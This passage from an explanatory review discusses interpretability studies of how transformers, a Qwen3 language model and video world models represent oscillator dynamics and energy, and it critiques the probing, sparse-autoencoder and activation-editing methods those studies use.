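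The fourth test was hard to pass. The researchers trained 25 transformers on y = wx and tried to edit each one so that it behaved as if *w* were 0.5. This worked in four, partly worked in five and failed in 16. Some failures may come from a clumsy edit, and others from transformers that never compute *w*. If the first pair is (0.2, 0.1) and the next *x* is 0.6, a transformer could calculate that *w* is 0.5 and multiply it by 0.6, or calculate that 0.6 is three times 0.2 and triple the first *y*. Both methods give 0.3, but the second has no *w* to edit.

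### All three intermediates were there

For the oscillator, the researchers trained another 25 transformers, with one to five layers, on 5,000 series of 65 states. The frequency and time step varied between series, so a transformer had to infer them from the earlier states. The table shows the results for oscillators without friction. The first and third rows give the highest value found.

| Measure | Linear multistep | Taylor (third power) | Matrix exponential |
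|---|---|---|---|
| How well a probe reads the intermediate (R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Variation in activations explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Transformers that beat guessing after the edit | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

For the last row, the researchers replaced a layer's activations with ones reconstructed from the intermediate alone. Guessing means always predicting the average, which is easy to beat, but the errors with the matrix exponential were also about ten times smaller than with the other two methods. The researchers also reconstructed the activations for a different time step and checked whether the predictions changed to match. The matrix exponential again worked best, even in the transformer whose activations the other two methods explained best.

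Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the transformers probably use the matrix exponential, e^(AΔt), and suspect that the other two intermediates are byproducts. To check this, they generated artificial activations from e^(AΔt) alone and looked for the other two intermediates there. The scores were close to those from the real transformers. This result makes sense because all three quantities depend on the same frequency and time step. When the step is short, e^(AΔt) is nearly the same as AΔt plus a constant matrix, so a probe that can recover one can nearly recover the other.

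The comparison slightly favours the matrix exponential. Without friction, it contains three different numbers that vary between series, while each rival method contains two. Three numbers can usually explain more of the variation in a layer than two, whatever the transformer is computing.

### What several methods in one network could mean

The scores of 0.84, 0.67 and 0.66 would fit a network that uses one method and encodes the others as side effects. They would also fit one that runs several methods at once, as Claude appears to do when it adds two numbers, and Kantamneni and colleagues accept that other methods may be working alongside the matrix exponential. The scores don't measure how often the transformers used each method.

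Damaging one intermediate could help tell these apart. Suppose the weight is at x = 1 and the time step is 1. If damaging e^(AΔt) moved the prediction from 0.5403 to almost exactly 0.5000, the transformer would seem to have a Taylor expansion as a backup method. If the prediction became nonsense, there would be no sign of a second method.

The transformer might also use a method that isn't on the list. Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, use the fact that an oscillator's next position follows exactly from its last two. Without friction, the rule is

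next position = 2cos(ωΔt) × current position − previous position.

This gives 0.5403 in the example, the same as the matrix exponential. The two agree for every time step, so changing the step can't distinguish them. Probing for e^(AΔt) doesn't exclude the rule either, because 2cos(ωΔt) is the sum of two entries of that matrix.

The architecture can rule out some methods, though. Duthé and colleagues trained a simplified transformer with a single attention head, which could only take a weighted average of the past positions and multiply it by a constant. It could model a stiff spring, where both coefficients in the rule were negative, but not a softer one, where they had opposite signs. Adding a second head let it model both. Kantamneni and colleagues' transformers also had one head per layer, but their inputs included velocities and they had more ways to combine them, so this limit probably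 doesn't apply.

### The matrix exponential can be a fit

A program can get the matrix exponential from the data without using an equation of motion, although the name suggests that the transformer starts from one and solves it. With ω = 1 and a time step of 1, the first three states are (1, 0), (0.540, −0.841) and (−0.416, −0.909). Only one matrix, e^(AΔt), turns the first state into the second and the second into the third. A program that looks for the best linear rule connecting each state to the next will find this matrix, whatever the numbers represent.

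As with the exponential curve in the drug problem, finding the matrix doesn't show how the transformer got it. The transformer could estimate the frequency and the time step and then compute sines and cosines, which would be the closest thing here to deriving the matrix from a formula. It could also fit the matrix directly to the states.

One way to tell them apart is to give a transformer trained only on frictionless springs a series that follows some other linear rule. The transformer should continue the series correctly if it fits matrices in general, but turn it into an oscillation if it uses a method specific to springs. In a similar test, Kantamneni and colleagues found that transformers trained only on springs that swing as they come to rest could also predict springs with so much friction that they return without swinging. The researchers take this as a sign of a numerical method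 that works for both kinds of spring, as a fitted matrix also would.

The results for springs with friction were much weaker. A probe could read the matrix exponential with an R² of only 0.54, hardly better than the 0.51 for the multistep intermediate. All the intermediates together explained less than a quarter of the variation in the activations. The researchers suggest that the transformers may use a method outside their list, or may need less precision because the motion dies away.

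They had also shortened the time steps to at most a thirteenth of a cycle. Over the longest step, a frictionless weight released from x = 1 moves to 0.8855. The second-order Taylor expansion gives 0.8832, so approximate methods would have been good enough. Training on frictionless springs with equally short steps would show whether the friction or the step length made the difference.

### Energy inside a language model

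These transformers were trained only on oscillators. In *Uncovering Emergent Physics Representations Learned In-Context by Large Language Models*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) looked for physical quantities in Qwen3, a general language model. They simulated three masses joined by springs and three coupled pendulums, whose motion is chaotic. The prompt contained only a list of between 64 and 1,024 past values of one coordinate, and Qwen3 had to predict the next 32. Its errors generally fell as the list got longer.

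The researchers trained 85 sparse autoencoders, one for each combination of 17 layers and five context lengths. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features correlated with the system's total, kinetic or potential energy much more strongly than with random numbers. For the springs, the correlations rose as the context got longer. For the pendulums, the correlation with kinetic energy first fell and then rose in the longest contexts. The middle layers generally had the strongest correlations with total energy.

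The random numbers are a weak baseline for total energy, which stays constant within a frictionless trajectory. Their correlations shrank as the context grew, which suggests that the researchers drew a new number for each time point. If the analysis used the same ten trajectories as the forecasting test, total energy took only ten different values. Of 10,000 unrelated features that also stay constant within a trajectory, more than 50 would correlate above 0.8 with those values by chance. Giving each trajectory a single random number would be a fairer comparison.

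Another objection is that Qwen3 could have picked up total energy only indirectly, from the shape of the motion, because the researchers rescaled each list to a standard range before putting it in the prompt. If every displacement and velocity in the spring system doubles, the energy quadruples, but the rescaled list stays the same. This objection applies less to kinetic and potential energy, because they rise and fall during a trajectory and the list shows when.

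A revised version of the study used Qwen3-14B, gave it the positions of all the masses together and told it that they came from a coupled mass-spring system. The strongest correlations were with the Lagrangian, which is kinetic energy minus potential energy. They were higher when the forecast succeeded than when it failed, and the peak correlation rose with model size across models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But a correlation with the Lagrangian is not necessarily a sign of advanced physics. For a single frictionless spring, the Lagrangian per unit mass is a constant minus ω²x², so any feature that tracks the square of the position will correlate with it perfectly within a trajectory.

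### Recalled physics or a summary of the data

For a single spring, the energy per unit of mass is ½ω²a², where *a* is the size of the swing. Anyone continuing the curve by eye would keep the swings the same size, which keeps the energy the same even if they have never heard of energy. A feature that tracks energy could therefore be a summary of the data useful for forecasting.

Evidence from a model trained without text supports this. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) trains DreamerV3, a network that predicts future video frames, only on clips of a swinging pendulum. It then automatically searches the network's activations for a quantity that stays constant within a clip and differs between clips. In three trained networks, this quantity correlated with the pendulum's energy at 0.967 to 0.975. These networks could not have learned about energy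 from text, so an energy-like quantity can come from the data alone.

High correlations didn't always require training, either. The same search gave correlations from 0.170 to 0.908 in six networks with random weights. Energy is almost the only quantity that stays constant as a frictionless pendulum swings, so any network that preserves the angle and speed in some form can yield something like it. Bao also trained three networks on a pendulum with friction, which has no such constant, and the search found none. Finding a conserved quantity therefore suggests that the motion has one, but doesn't show that the network learned it.

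Better forecasts from longer lists are not enough to show that the model uses physics. *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) discusses "context parroting", a method that finds the past stretch most like the latest values and repeats whatever followed it. This method requires no physics, but it also tends to improve with a longer history because there are more stretches to choose from.

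Language models can compute a useful quantity from numbers in the prompt. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B* (2026), Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues gave the model 29 numbers in which a sequence of steps, such as +2 and then −5, eventually repeats from a different starting point. To predict the next number, the model has to find the matching step and add it to the last number. A linear probe could recover the needed step from the activations where that step first occurred.

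The researchers then ran the model on a list that repeated the number 100 and inserted activations from a real sequence. The model became more likely to answer 100 plus that sequence's step, and the effect was concentrated at the place that stored the step. So the model can take a step from one sequence and add it to a number from another.

That causal test covered only 100 sequences that the model had predicted perfectly. Over all 10,000 sequences, the model's average error was 4.3. Repeating the last number would give an average error of about 5 if steps of every size from 1 to 9 were equally common. The method exists in the model, but it doesn't seem to work reliably.

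### Changing the energy

Song and colleagues' original version included a causal test. In the four layers with the highest correlations, they zeroed the 1% of features most closely related to energy, and the forecasts got worse. Like the edits proposed for the orbit transformer, this test needs a control, such as zeroing equally active features unrelated to energy.

The revised version replaces this test with an estimate of how much a tiny change in each activation would affect the probability of the answer. It then compares the size of that effect to how strongly the activation correlates with energy and other quantities, including the squares of position and velocity. These comparisons are useful, but the method only estimates the effects of tiny changes and doesn't show what the model would predict if the energy were different.

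Liao and Cao found that their networks for a pendulum, like those for orbits, encoded energy without seeming to use it. A probe read the energy with an R² of 1.00, but replacing the encoded energy with that of another state had almost no effect on the predicted next state (a correlation of −0.01). The same was true of networks that received a history of states, including transformers, and of Poseidon-B, a large pretrained model of fluid flow.

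When they trained an extra output to predict the pendulum's highest point from the same activations, changing the energy did affect it, with a correlation of 0.97. They conclude that a network's objective determines whether it uses a quantity. The setup of this test partly guarantees that result, since the new output had to learn to use something equivalent to energy. The test is more useful as evidence that their edit can detect when a quantity is used.

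Energy may matter more over longer forecasts. When Bao's trained networks predicted 50 frames without seeing new video, their energy-like quantity drifted. Pulling it back towards its starting value at each step reduced the error by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three networks, whereas holding a random quantity constant typically raised the error by about 54%. But in one network, three of the 20 random quantities did better than the energy-like one. The correction also shows only that keeping energy constant helps a forecast, not that the network was using energy before the correction.

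Other physical features do affect predictions. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) compared the activations for smooth and swirling flows in Walrus, a model trained on physical simulations. Adding the difference to the activations for a smooth flow produced vortices, and subtracting it from those for a swirling flow removed them. They leave open whether Walrus then simulates the new flow correctly or only makes it look right. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reports similar control over a video model's internal representation of physical plausibility, but has not yet turned the altered activations back into video.

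None of these edits sets a language model's internal representation of energy to a chosen value. If Qwen3 uses such a representation to predict the motion of a spring in its prompt, doubling the represented energy should make the predicted swings about 1.41 times as wide. This result would still not show whether the representation came from physics or from the list, because editing a stored measure of swing size would have the same effect.

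Changing the prompt's description of the spring could help show whether a model is using recalled physics or continuing the pattern. Suppose the prompt says that a spring has no friction, but its successive peaks are 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90. A model that applies conservation of energy should keep the next peak near 0.90, while one that continues the pattern should predict about 0.86. If adding the words "no friction" moved the prediction from 0.86 to 0.90, the model would be using physics it learned in training. If the prediction stayed at 0.86, the model might still have recalled the law but treated the description as wrong, so this test can provide better evidence for recalled physics than against it.
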